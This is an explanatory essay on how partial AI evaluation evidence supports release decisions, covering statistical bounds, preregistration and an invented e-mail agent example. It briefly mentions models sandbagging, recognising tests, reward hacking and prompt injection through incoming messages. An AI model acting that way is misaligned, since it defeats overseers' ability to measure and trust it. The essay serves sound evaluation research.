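# Stating what partial evidence shows about an AI system: claims, confidence and scope for decision-makers

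## From a test result to a decision

An evaluation of an AI system is a planned test of what the system can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. In the simplest case, according to an engineering post by Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), a tester gives the system an input and applies a grading rule to the output. The input may be a single question, a long conversation, or a task for which the system gets tools and a computer environment. For such a task, the grader looks at what the system has done in that environment. As OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment*, developers cannot test every situation a system will meet in use, so they rely on proxies, meaning tests and observations in narrower settings. Evaluations therefore give partial evidence, and someone still has to use it to decide whether to release a system, restrict it or hold it back.

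### Who runs the tests, and what waits on them

Companies that build AI systems do much of the testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Governments also have testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts the international network of these institutes among the field's notable developments. Outside organisations also run tests, including the nonprofits METR, which evaluates the most advanced models, and SecureBio, which looks at what models can do in biology. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives one developer's reason for wanting outside evaluators. The company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so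 it lets evaluators see the material and has them share their evidence and conclusions. In October 2026 it began to give a METR team access close to an employee's.

The most obvious decision is whether to release a model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests that leads up to this decision. Developers can also add safeguards or limit who has access. In May 2025 Anthropic used its test results to choose safeguards, and put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter protection standard than Claude Sonnet 4. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Mythos* that in April 2026 the company released that model only to cybersecurity firms, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. Some decisions come before a model is finished.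 OpenAI tracks signs of misaligned behaviour (behaviour contrary to what the developer intends) during training, and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a training run.

### Finding, interpretation, claim, decision

A test result alone does not determine the decision that people base on it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, takes two questions from graduate school journal clubs, where students critique scientific papers: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support? In her example, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. But cells would also contain less if they broke the protein down faster, so the claim could be wrong even if the measurement is accurate.

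Reasoning from a test result takes more steps for AI systems because it ends in a decision. One example is an imaginary chatbot tested with questions about suicide and self-harm.

1. Finding: the chatbot declined to answer every question in the test.
2. Interpretation: it reliably withholds dangerous information on this subject.
3. Claim: it is safe for people in distress to use.
4. Decision: release it with no further protection for such people.

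Each step down this list needs its own argument. The finding already depends on the grader. Developers often use another AI model to grade, and Business Standard notes that such a grader may pass a response because it carries a warning, even though it also contains the harmful information. Moving from the finding to the interpretation requires an argument that the test questions resemble what users do. Users can rephrase, and a model that declines a first message may comply by the fifth. Even if the model never complies, and the finding and the interpretation are both true, the claim can still be false. A person in crisis may need sympathy and a route to human help, so a chatbot that only refuses can be unsafe for the people the claim is about. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic counts a bare refusal to engage as a failure in itself.

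Moving from a claim to a decision also requires weighing the consequences of being wrong in either direction, which no test measures. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined developers' tests for biological risk and concluded that they give no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. It also judged Anthropic largely justified in switching on stricter precautions, since the danger remained plausible after the tests. These judgments are consistent because evidence too weak to establish a danger can still justify a precaution against it.

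### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do when a person works to bring it out, while a propensity is something it tends to do in use. A locksmith, for example, has the capability to open your front door but presumably no propensity to do it.

Claims about capability and propensity need different evidence. One success in a hundred attempts may be enough to show that a system can write a working exploit, but a claim about propensity needs evidence of how often the behaviour occurs and under which conditions. The test set-up also depends on the claim. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks for the strongest credible tools and budget when the claim is about how much a system can do, and for identical tasks, scoring and budget when the claim is that one system outperforms another.

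For some years, the case for releasing a model rested on capability alone. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (January 2025) summarizes the argument that a system that cannot do dangerous things must be safe to release. In that article, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that arguments from inability would fail within a year. They have certainly failed in cybersecurity. In November 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities in its own framework, and deployed it with stronger safeguards, according to the system card (the report a developer issues with a new model) quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The case for releasing such a system has to rest on what it tends to do and whether the safeguards hold. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives safety evaluations roughly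 this role. They measure a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm and how severe the harm would be, and leave specific capabilities to other tests.

### Chance, and the wrong measure

Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 cybersecurity questions correctly, and the testers drew the questions at random from a much larger set. Its score on the whole set is probably close to 60%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's score and the score on the whole set, is about 4.9 percentage points. Asking more questions reduces the uncertainty due to chance. With 10,000 questions and the same score, the standard error would be about 0.5 points.

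A larger test gives a more precise score, but its questions may still have little to do with breaking into a computer. If an AI system scores 60%, give or take half a point, on a quiz about security vocabulary, decision-makers still don't know whether it can break into one. Researchers say a test has construct validity when it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmarks for language models, makes separate recommendations to use statistical methods when comparing models and to justify construct validity.

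An error bar covers only the uncertainty due to chance, but it is easily mistaken for a statement of all the uncertainty. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to a pass/fail rate, which treats the frequency of failures in the test as a calibrated probability and ignores how bad each failure would be. Halving a model's score for toxic language need not halve the harm, according to the paper. Results can also shift with small design choices, such as turning open questions into multiple-choice ones or rearranging the answer options, as Ryan reports from Anthropic's post. Repeating a test in the same format, even a thousand times, will not reveal that shift.

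### Why presence is easier to show than absence

When a system completes a task, it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on capability and deny that evaluations can establish an upper bound. A failure does not establish one because it has many possible explanations. If a system does not manage to break into a test server, it may lack the skill. It may have the skill, but the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts, which is inadequate elicitation, the effort to bring out what a system can do. The system may have refused, or it may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly, which evaluators call sandbagging. The server may also have had a fault that would have stopped anyone from breaking in.

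Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which poor elicitation explained a low score. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of vulnerability. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model new scaffolding, which is software that supplies tools and organises the work. The model then exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. Treating the first score as an upper limit on the model's ability would have understated that ability by a factor of twenty.

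A success needs checking too, so Barnett and Thiergart slightly overstate the case when they write that a completed task establishes the capability conclusively. The test questions may have appeared in the training data, or the model may have found a way to pass without doing the work. A tester can often catch these problems by reading what the model did. Drawing a conclusion from a failure is harder, because the tester must rule out every other explanation on the list and any that nobody has thought of. The value of a null result (a test that found no failure, no dangerous capability or no significant difference) depends on whether the test could have detected what it was looking for.

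The same asymmetry applies to propensities. Evaluators sometimes build honeypots, situations in which a system could do harm and seemingly get away with it. Bad behaviour in a honeypot shows that the system will behave badly in at least one setting, but a system that behaves well there might still behave badly elsewhere, or might have recognised the test. People can also read too much into a failure, as they do when a staged one reaches the newspapers. One failure in a scenario built to provoke it proves that the behaviour can occur under those conditions, but provides almost no evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter it.

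### What developers and evaluators say about their own science

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) described many evaluation suites as limited indicators of capability or safety. In a November 2026 post, Anthropic was blunter, explaining that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Better scores show that a model is safer only if the evals cover the harms that matter and a good overall score does not hide poor results in some areas. The second condition matters in practice, because Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported an overall rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as its predecessor's, but also some increases in misaligned behaviour.

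In its November post, Anthropic recommends that testers work with measurement specialists and subject experts to define what they want to measure before they test. Testers should say whether a test observes how a model behaves or is meant to show that an intervention changed the behaviour. They should count needless refusals as well as harmful compliance, check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document the configuration so that others can repeat the test. Anthropic also wants tests to run in controlled environments. After incidents of its own, it temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access.

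The recommendation on conversations changes the numbers most. Anthropic has one AI model play the user and reply to the tested model, and counts the whole conversation as a failure if any of the tested model's responses is inappropriate. If a model gives an inappropriate response 1% of the time, independently each time, it will fail nearly 10% of ten-response conversations (1 − 0.99^10). Readers therefore need to know whether a report counts responses or conversations to interpret its failure rate.

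OpenAI has some evidence that comparisons between models carry over from tests to real use better than measured rates do. In a recent study, it found that models that often reasoned about the test itself heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the reverse of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. This is one developer's study of its own models, and OpenAI warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

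Much of the worry is about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken behavioural evidence. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in an open statement quoted by NPR, saying that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where the models believe nobody is watching.

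The outside evaluators who spoke to NPR were hardly more comfortable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said it is very difficult to generalize results much beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, thinks the field has not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI, and that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation. Neither the evaluators nor the developers conclude that testing is pointless. Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit Transluce ranks evaluation results among the industry's best evidence on safety, and Mallen himself sees fairly strong evidence for a rather bold claim of absence, that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of some long-term goal.

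Some limits come from schedules and business relationships rather than from science. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release, reduced the scope of its assessment, and got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Four days is enough time to come across a dangerous capability, but very little time to search thoroughly enough to report that there isn't one. Evaluators' financial ties to developers and reliance on them for access are a further complication. Accenture, the consulting firm whose staff now evaluate Anthropic from the inside, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. METR discloses that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms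 with developers.

An evaluator can at least state such limits where readers will see them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, open their review for METR by stating that it is relatively lightweight and rests solely on Anthropic's internal report. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but that it redacted nothing and their conclusions did not change. Readers can therefore tell from the opening that the reviewers assessed Anthropic's account of its models and ran no tests on the models for the review.

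## Writing down the decision and the claim it needs

Limits like these are easier to state when the testers decided beforehand what the test was for. In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) of Microsoft propose a six-step procedure that starts with the test's purpose. They write about whole products, meaning a model together with its tools, permissions and data. The "illusion" is the false assurance people get when they take a test result as proof of more than the test measured.

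1. Begin with the decision. State the proposed action, the alternatives and the exact claim that would justify the action.
2. Specify the risk: the harm, the people it would affect, the route by which it could happen, and the product configuration and conditions.
3. Decide what the test is for, then design and run it.
4. Interpret the result. State the narrowest claim it supports and the inferences it does not support.
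5. Have an independent reviewer, or one from another department, challenge the argument. Keep a record of disagreements.
6. Decide. Record who decided, what uncertainty that person accepted, and which changes would trigger a new review.

Each record closes with a short synthesis that ties the evidence to the recommended action. Palia and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown that the procedure improves decisions, and that firms could fill in the forms without doing the thinking. But the first step takes little effort, and skipping it causes a lot of trouble later. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for concluding that their models' capabilities are not too dangerous, usually without explaining how the test results, which often look strong, support that conclusion.

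### An invented example

An invented firm has an AI agent that writes e-mail, and an employee currently approves every message. The firm is deciding whether to let the agent send e-mail without approval, for 200,000 tasks a quarter. It is worried about wrongful disclosure, in which the agent sends confidential information to someone with no right to see it. The firm would accept 10 wrongful disclosures a quarter, or 1 in 20,000 tasks. Its testers wrote 60 task templates with 10 variants each, and the agent made no wrongful disclosures in the resulting 600 simulated tasks.

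Before the test, the firm should have written something like this:

- Action: let the agent send e-mail without approval from next quarter.
- Alternatives: keep approval for every message, drop it only for messages to colleagues, or postpone the decision and test more.
- Who decides: the chief operating officer.
- Claim: in the firm's ordinary work next quarter, this version of the agent, with its present tools and permissions, will make a wrongful disclosure in at most 1 in 20,000 tasks on average.

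"The agent is safe to send e-mail" does not work as a claim, because people could keep asserting it after almost any result. The longer version specifies what testers should count and how. The method matters because an agent's own report that it sent or withheld something is weak evidence. For e-mail, Palia and colleagues would check the content, the recipient and whether the message was delivered.

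The words "on average" affect which claim the firm needs. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 20,000 and disclosures occurred independently, the firm would still have about a 42% chance of more than 10 disclosures in a quarter. A firm that could not tolerate more than 10 would need a stricter claim. To reduce that chance to 5%, the rate would have to be about 1 in 32,000.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to show how narrow a useful claim can be. Employment lawyers in Ontario want to use an AI research tool and propose to authorise it for only two questions: whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice is reasonable. The request must be in English and give the relevant dates and facts, and a lawyer must review every line of the answer. Reynolds defines the use this narrowly because a phrase like "legal tasks" fits both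 a benchmark's questions and a law firm's work, so a broad claim makes evidence about the benchmark look like evidence about the firm.

### What a test can be for

The firm's claim is about a rate, but many tests can't be used to estimate rates because their designers had another purpose. The table lists four common purposes and, for each, claims about the e-mail agent that a suitable test could and could not support.

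| Purpose | A claim the test can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | The agent can disclose a client's file when an attacker hides instructions in an incoming message. | The agent discloses files in 3% of its ordinary tasks. |
| Comparing versions | The new version makes fewer disclosures than the old one on the same tasks. | The new version is good enough to release. |
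| Checking a safeguard | The outgoing-mail filter stopped the disclosures that the testers provoked. | Nobody can get a disclosure past the filter. |
| Estimating a rate | In tasks like those sampled, the agent makes a disclosure at most once in a stated number of tasks. | No attacker can provoke a disclosure. |

People who look for failures choose the inputs most likely to produce them, so the share of their attempts that cause a failure depends on how hard and how cleverly they looked. Estimating a failure rate requires a defined population of uses and a fair sample from it.

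In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took conversations that users had with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. They compared this method with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. On the categories where both methods applied, and for kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts predicted it 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Even a test built to estimate rates can still be far off. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of one form of reward hacking (gaming the signal a model is trained on), but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

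A test that only finds failures can still settle a decision. Palia and colleagues give the example of a model that provides usable help with building a chemical weapon on one occasion. One verified case may be enough to justify restricting access, and a failure rate would add little.

Testers learn little from comparing two versions, even with identical tasks and scoring, if the tasks cannot show a difference. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) give an example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI gave o1 and o3 a virology test in an easier multiple-choice format, and both scored 59%. When the test's designers later used their harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Detecting a difference can also take far more prompts than finding a single failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that testers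 need about 3,679 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting that a harm rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. By contrast, 299 prompts give testers a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a model with a 1% harm rate.

Testing a safeguard requires attempts at the behavior it is meant to stop. If the e-mail agent never tried to disclose anything in the 600 tasks, a filter on outgoing mail had nothing to block, and the clean result is no evidence that the filter works. The testers would have to provoke attempts, and what they learned would still depend on their skill and budget.

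### Fixing the claim before the result

After seeing a result, people can usually find a reading that suits them by changing the scoring rule, the threshold or the claim. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent effect. Other sciences usually guard against this with preregistration, which means recording the plan and the criteria, in public or with a credible third party, before seeing any results. The same paper calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

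In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, whether they chose those ranges before the test, and what evidence would have changed their conclusion. Their sample wording uses a laboratory troubleshooting test on which novices score 60%. A lower score is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, while a score of 60% or more is only some evidence that it has the skill and calls for further testing. Readers need to know when a threshold supports a firmer conclusion on one side than on the other.

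Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. None of the reports gave concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions about capability. The companies wrote them before the standard existed, but scientists had long been asking each other what would change their minds.

If the e-mail firm's agent just meets the limit of 1 disclosure in 20,000 tasks, it has about a 3% chance of making any disclosure in 600 ordinary tasks. One verified disclosure would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, provided the simulated tasks were no more likely to prompt a disclosure than real ones. The firm could write down before the test that a single disclosure stops the release until someone finds the cause.

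The firm should also write down a weaker claim to fall back on. Otherwise, if a null result doesn't support the claim the team hoped to make, the team will be tempted to make that claim anyway. Kaur ranks the claims a null result can support by how much testing each needs. The one that needs the least is an upper bound on the failure rate, which any number of independent trials can supply. The firm's fallback could be that wrongful disclosures in simulated tasks of this kind occur no more often than that bound. The firm should add that this claim alone does not justify dropping approval.

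In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, Panossian (2026) went further than most by fixing both the criteria for success and the wording he could use for the outcome before his experiment began. The experiment was not about safety. One of its 20 statistical tests met the strict significance threshold. Panossian reported this as an isolated result and still gave the verdict "not supported", because the study had failed 89 of its 108 criteria.

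Preregistration need not bind people to a plan that turns out to be mistaken. McCaslin and colleagues allow evaluators to change an interpretation when they discover new factors, as long as they disclose the change.

### Setting a threshold, or admitting that there is none

A defensible threshold is based on the decision-maker's situation. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) considers an official who wants to protect critical infrastructure. Malicious code that ordinary security products would catch is probably no threat to networks that use those products. The paper therefore sets the threshold at code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time, and suggests testing the code against the security products that the infrastructure uses. The e-mail firm's limit of 10 disclosures has a similar basis if 10 is the number the firm could detect, report and correct in a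 quarter.

"No worse than the last model" is a poor substitute for the claim a decision needs because, as McCaslin and colleagues warn, each model can look acceptable beside the one before while the capability they all share grows to a worrying level.

Sometimes nobody can defend a numerical limit for a harm. Palia and colleagues say that the record then "should not manufacture one from a score", for example by setting the safe level at 70 after a model has scored 72. They accept "insufficient evidence" as a legitimate outcome. The firm could record that outcome and state its other grounds separately, so that readers can disagree with them without mistaking them for a test result: "We have no defensible limit for this harm. The test found no disclosure in 600 simulated tasks. That is insufficient evidence to claim that the risk is acceptable. The chief operating officer is deciding on the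 other grounds listed below and will review the decision in three months."

### How much evidence the decision needs

Where a threshold does exist, the decision-maker can calculate how strong the evidence has to be. Kaur derives the rule from the costs of the two possible mistakes. The loss ratio L is the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly holding back an acceptable one. Releasing is the better choice when its expected cost is no higher than the expected cost of holding back:

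P(unsafe) × cost of releasing an unsafe system ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of holding back an acceptable one

Both probabilities are those that hold after the test. Dividing both sides by P(acceptable) and by the cost of releasing an unsafe system gives:

odds of "unsafe" after the test ≤ 1/L

The odds of "unsafe" are the probability that the system is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable. By Bayes' rule, a test result changes these odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is if the system is unsafe, divided by how probable it is if the system is acceptable:

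odds after the test = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Substituting this into the line above gives the requirement:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds)

Suppose the e-mail firm thinks that releasing an unsafe agent would be ten times as bad as needlessly keeping approval for an acceptable one, so L = 10. Before the test it considers the two possibilities equally likely, so the prior odds are 1. It should drop approval only if the odds of "unsafe" after the test are at most 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. The likelihood ratio must then be at most 1/(10 × 1) = 0.1, which means a clean result must be at most a tenth as probable from an unsafe agent as from an acceptable one. Whether 600 clean tasks meet that requirement depends on how often an unsafe agent would also produce a clean result on all 600.

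Rare harms make the requirement hard to meet. Kaur considers a regulator with L = 100 and even prior odds that needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. Suppose an acceptable model causes harm at half the rate of an unsafe one. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, the regulator needs 915 independent trials without harm. At 1 in 1,000 it needs 9,204, and at 1 in 10,000 it needs 92,097.

The rule simplifies by treating every unsafe system as equally bad. An agent that makes a disclosure in 1 task in 19,000 and one that does so in 1 task in 19 are both over the firm's limit, but the first would be barely noticeable and the second would be a catastrophe. People who choose L should say which failure rate they have in mind.

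### Who sets the loss ratio and the prior

Kaur writes that the required likelihood ratio is not arbitrary, because it follows from the loss ratio and the prior odds, but somebody still has to choose those two numbers. The formula makes these choices explicit, so Kaur asks evaluators to publish both numbers in the reporting template.

The loss ratio is mostly a value judgment. In Reynolds's legal case, the final authorisation combines the evidence with values, the available alternatives, professional obligations and institutional authority. The e-mail firm would save time, but many of the disclosures would harm its clients, so it would set L too low if it counted only the harm to itself. The people who would be harmed, or a regulator acting for them, should have a say in setting L.

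AI developers have not made much progress on this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that companies rely on capability thresholds, which they apply in different ways, and that the acceptance of overall risk is underdeveloped. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 0% for its process of defining how much risk to tolerate, because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public what risk they would accept or asked regulators what should count as acceptable.

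The prior odds are a judgment of fact and should come from people who know the system's history. A predecessor's record is a sensible starting point. Williams and colleagues found that the previous model's rates predicted GPT-5.4's about as well overall as their simulation did, largely because many rates had hardly changed. The record is a poorer guide after a big change in the model or its tools. The prior must also leave out the test's own results, or the same evidence will count twice.

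Even odds are as much an assumption as any other prior. A low enough prior makes the test irrelevant. With L = 10 and prior odds of 1 to 20, the likelihood ratio only has to be 2 or lower, and a completely uninformative test has a ratio of 1. Whoever sets the prior can therefore decide the matter before anyone runs a test, so the firm should ask for the reasons behind the prior before the results come in.

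When people disagree about these numbers, it helps to calculate the requirement for each of their positions:

| | Prior odds 1 to 4 | Even prior odds | Prior odds 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| L = 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

If the test achieves a ratio of 0.001, everyone in the table can agree to release, and at 0.9 no one can, so arguing about L would not change the decision. Some disagreements also cancel out, because only the product of L and the prior odds matters. A manager who chooses L = 20 and prior odds of 1 to 2 needs a ratio of 0.1, as does a colleague who chooses L = 10 and even odds.

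The dispute matters when the result falls between the requirements, say at 0.05. More testing may resolve it. If it doesn't, the chief operating officer has to choose, and should record which values were rejected and why. McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask developers to summarise any notable disagreement over the results in their public reports and explain how they dealt with it.

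## Turning counts into bounds, including a count of zero

The e-mail firm's fallback claim still needs a numerical upper bound on the rate of wrongful disclosures in simulated tasks. An upper bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. The calculation fits on one line. Most mistakes come from deciding what to count beforehand or forgetting the calculation's assumptions afterwards.

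### What counts as one trial

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, and both must be counted in the same unit. Kaur recounts an example from the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic tried 328 prompts, and for 4 of them (1.2%) the model gave a response that was more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, so the rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.2%. Users receive individual responses, so a claim about what they will see needs the number of harmful responses.

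The gap between the two units widens as testers sample more responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The low figure is more relevant to a user who asks once, and the high one to a user who repeats the same request many times.

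When skilled people attack a system, each campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, because each message depends on the reply to the one before. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse this arithmetic in their own favour by counting the messages separately.

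The e-mail firm should count tasks, because it set its limit at 1 disclosure in 20,000 tasks. A task in which the agent sends three wrongful messages counts as one failure.

### An interval for an observed rate

Another 328 prompts from the same source would probably have produced a different number of failures. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. The usual approximation is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, a method that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for ordinary test scores. For 4 failures in 328 prompts, the standard error is 0.61 percentage points and the interval runs from 0.03% to 2.4%.

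The approximation works well for a score of 60% on a large test but poorly for a handful of failures, because the distribution of possible counts is then lopsided. The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, uses the true rates at which the result would become surprising as the ends of the interval. Only 2.5% of such tests would produce 4 or more failures if the true rate were 0.33%, and only 2.5% would produce 4 or fewer if it were 3.09%, so the exact 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. Its upper end, which matters most for safety, is about 0.7 percentage points higher than the approximation's.

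The 95% describes the method. If testers ran many such tests and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Intervals are easy to calculate, but researchers often leave them out. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed studies of whether hiring systems treat groups of applicants fairly. Of 28 reports of results, 21 gave a single figure with no measure of how much it might vary. Developers' reports may be no better. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm measure with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

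### When nothing went wrong

The approximate formula does not work when a test finds no failures. The observed rate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval is 0% plus or minus 0%, which, taken literally, would prove that the system is perfectly safe. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper about clinical studies, warns that the common approximations cannot be applied in this case.

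Medicine has long had to deal with it. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* imagines a hospital that puts low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds without cardiac monitors. None of the first 100 patients comes to harm. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients cannot show that it is zero. The bound takes four steps:

1. If the true failure rate is p, a single trial is clean with probability 1 − p.
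2. If the trials are independent, n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n.
3. The bound is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time: (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
4. Solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is the rate above which a count of zero would be less than 5% likely. For the 100 patients, it is 2.95%, or about 1 in 34.

When p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Taking logarithms in the third step gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and gave it for samples of more than 30 patients. At 30 trials the shortcut gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. At 10 trials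 the figures are 30% and 26%.

For the e-mail firm's 600 tasks without a failure, the exact upper bound is 0.498%, or about 0.5%. The test result is therefore compatible with about 1,000 wrongful disclosures in a quarter of 200,000 tasks, which is 100 times the 10 the firm would accept.

This bound puts the whole 5% on one side, whereas the interval for Claude 2 left 2.5% at each end. A two-sided interval for 600 clean tasks would reach 0.61%. Either convention is fine, but a report should state which one it uses.

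Treating the bound as a forecast is also a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later calculations. If the firm multiplied 1,000 disclosures by the cost of each one to decide whether human approval is worth paying for, it would be treating the highest rate compatible with the evidence as the expected rate. The expected rate also depends on the firm's prior, and supposedly neutral priors give different results. If the firm initially treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, it should expect about 330 disclosures a quarter after the clean run. If it uses Jeffreys' prior, another common default, it should expect about 170. The paper recommends basing the prior on the information people actually have, and being candid rather than conservative.

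### How often an unsafe system passes

The expression (1 − p)^n also gives the probability that a system with a known failure rate passes a test without a single failure. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification. A model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of showing no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and a 73% chance on the 313 prompts of another set, StrongREJECT. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring the probability below 5%, but the largest of the eight sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

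For the e-mail agent, the same calculation gives the following chances, if tasks are independent:

| True rate of wrongful disclosure | Expected disclosures a quarter | Chance of 600 clean tasks | Chance of 60,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 1,000 | 5% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 55% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 94% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 20,000 (the limit) | 10 | 97% | 5% |
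| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 99% | 55% |

An agent with a disclosure rate twenty times the limit would pass the firm's test more often than not. Completing 600 tasks without a disclosure therefore cannot establish the firm's original claim, although a single disclosure would have been strong evidence against it.

To show with a clean run that the rate is at most 1 in 20,000, the firm needs 59,914 independent tasks, or about 60,000, which is a hundred times as many as it ran. Even an agent with a rate one-fifth of the limit would fail this test 45% of the time, as the last row of the table shows. The firm can avoid some of these false alarms by running a longer test that allows one disclosure, provided that it sets the rule in advance. With about 95,000 tasks and at most one disclosure, an agent exactly at the limit would still pass only 5% of the time, while the better agent would pass about 75%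 of the time.

Starting again after a failure invalidates the guarantee. Suppose the agent makes a disclosure, someone calls it a fluke, and the testers begin a new run of 600. An agent with a disclosure rate of 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing any one run but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three, so the report has to count all the runs.

### Related test items

All these figures assume independent trials, but the firm wrote 60 templates and made 10 variants of each. If the agent safely handles one version of "send the contract to the client", it will probably handle the other nine safely too, so ten variants provide less information than ten unrelated tasks.

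Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. A value of 0 means that variants of a template are no more alike in outcome than tasks from different templates, and 1 means that all variants of a template have the same outcome. For groups of m items, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

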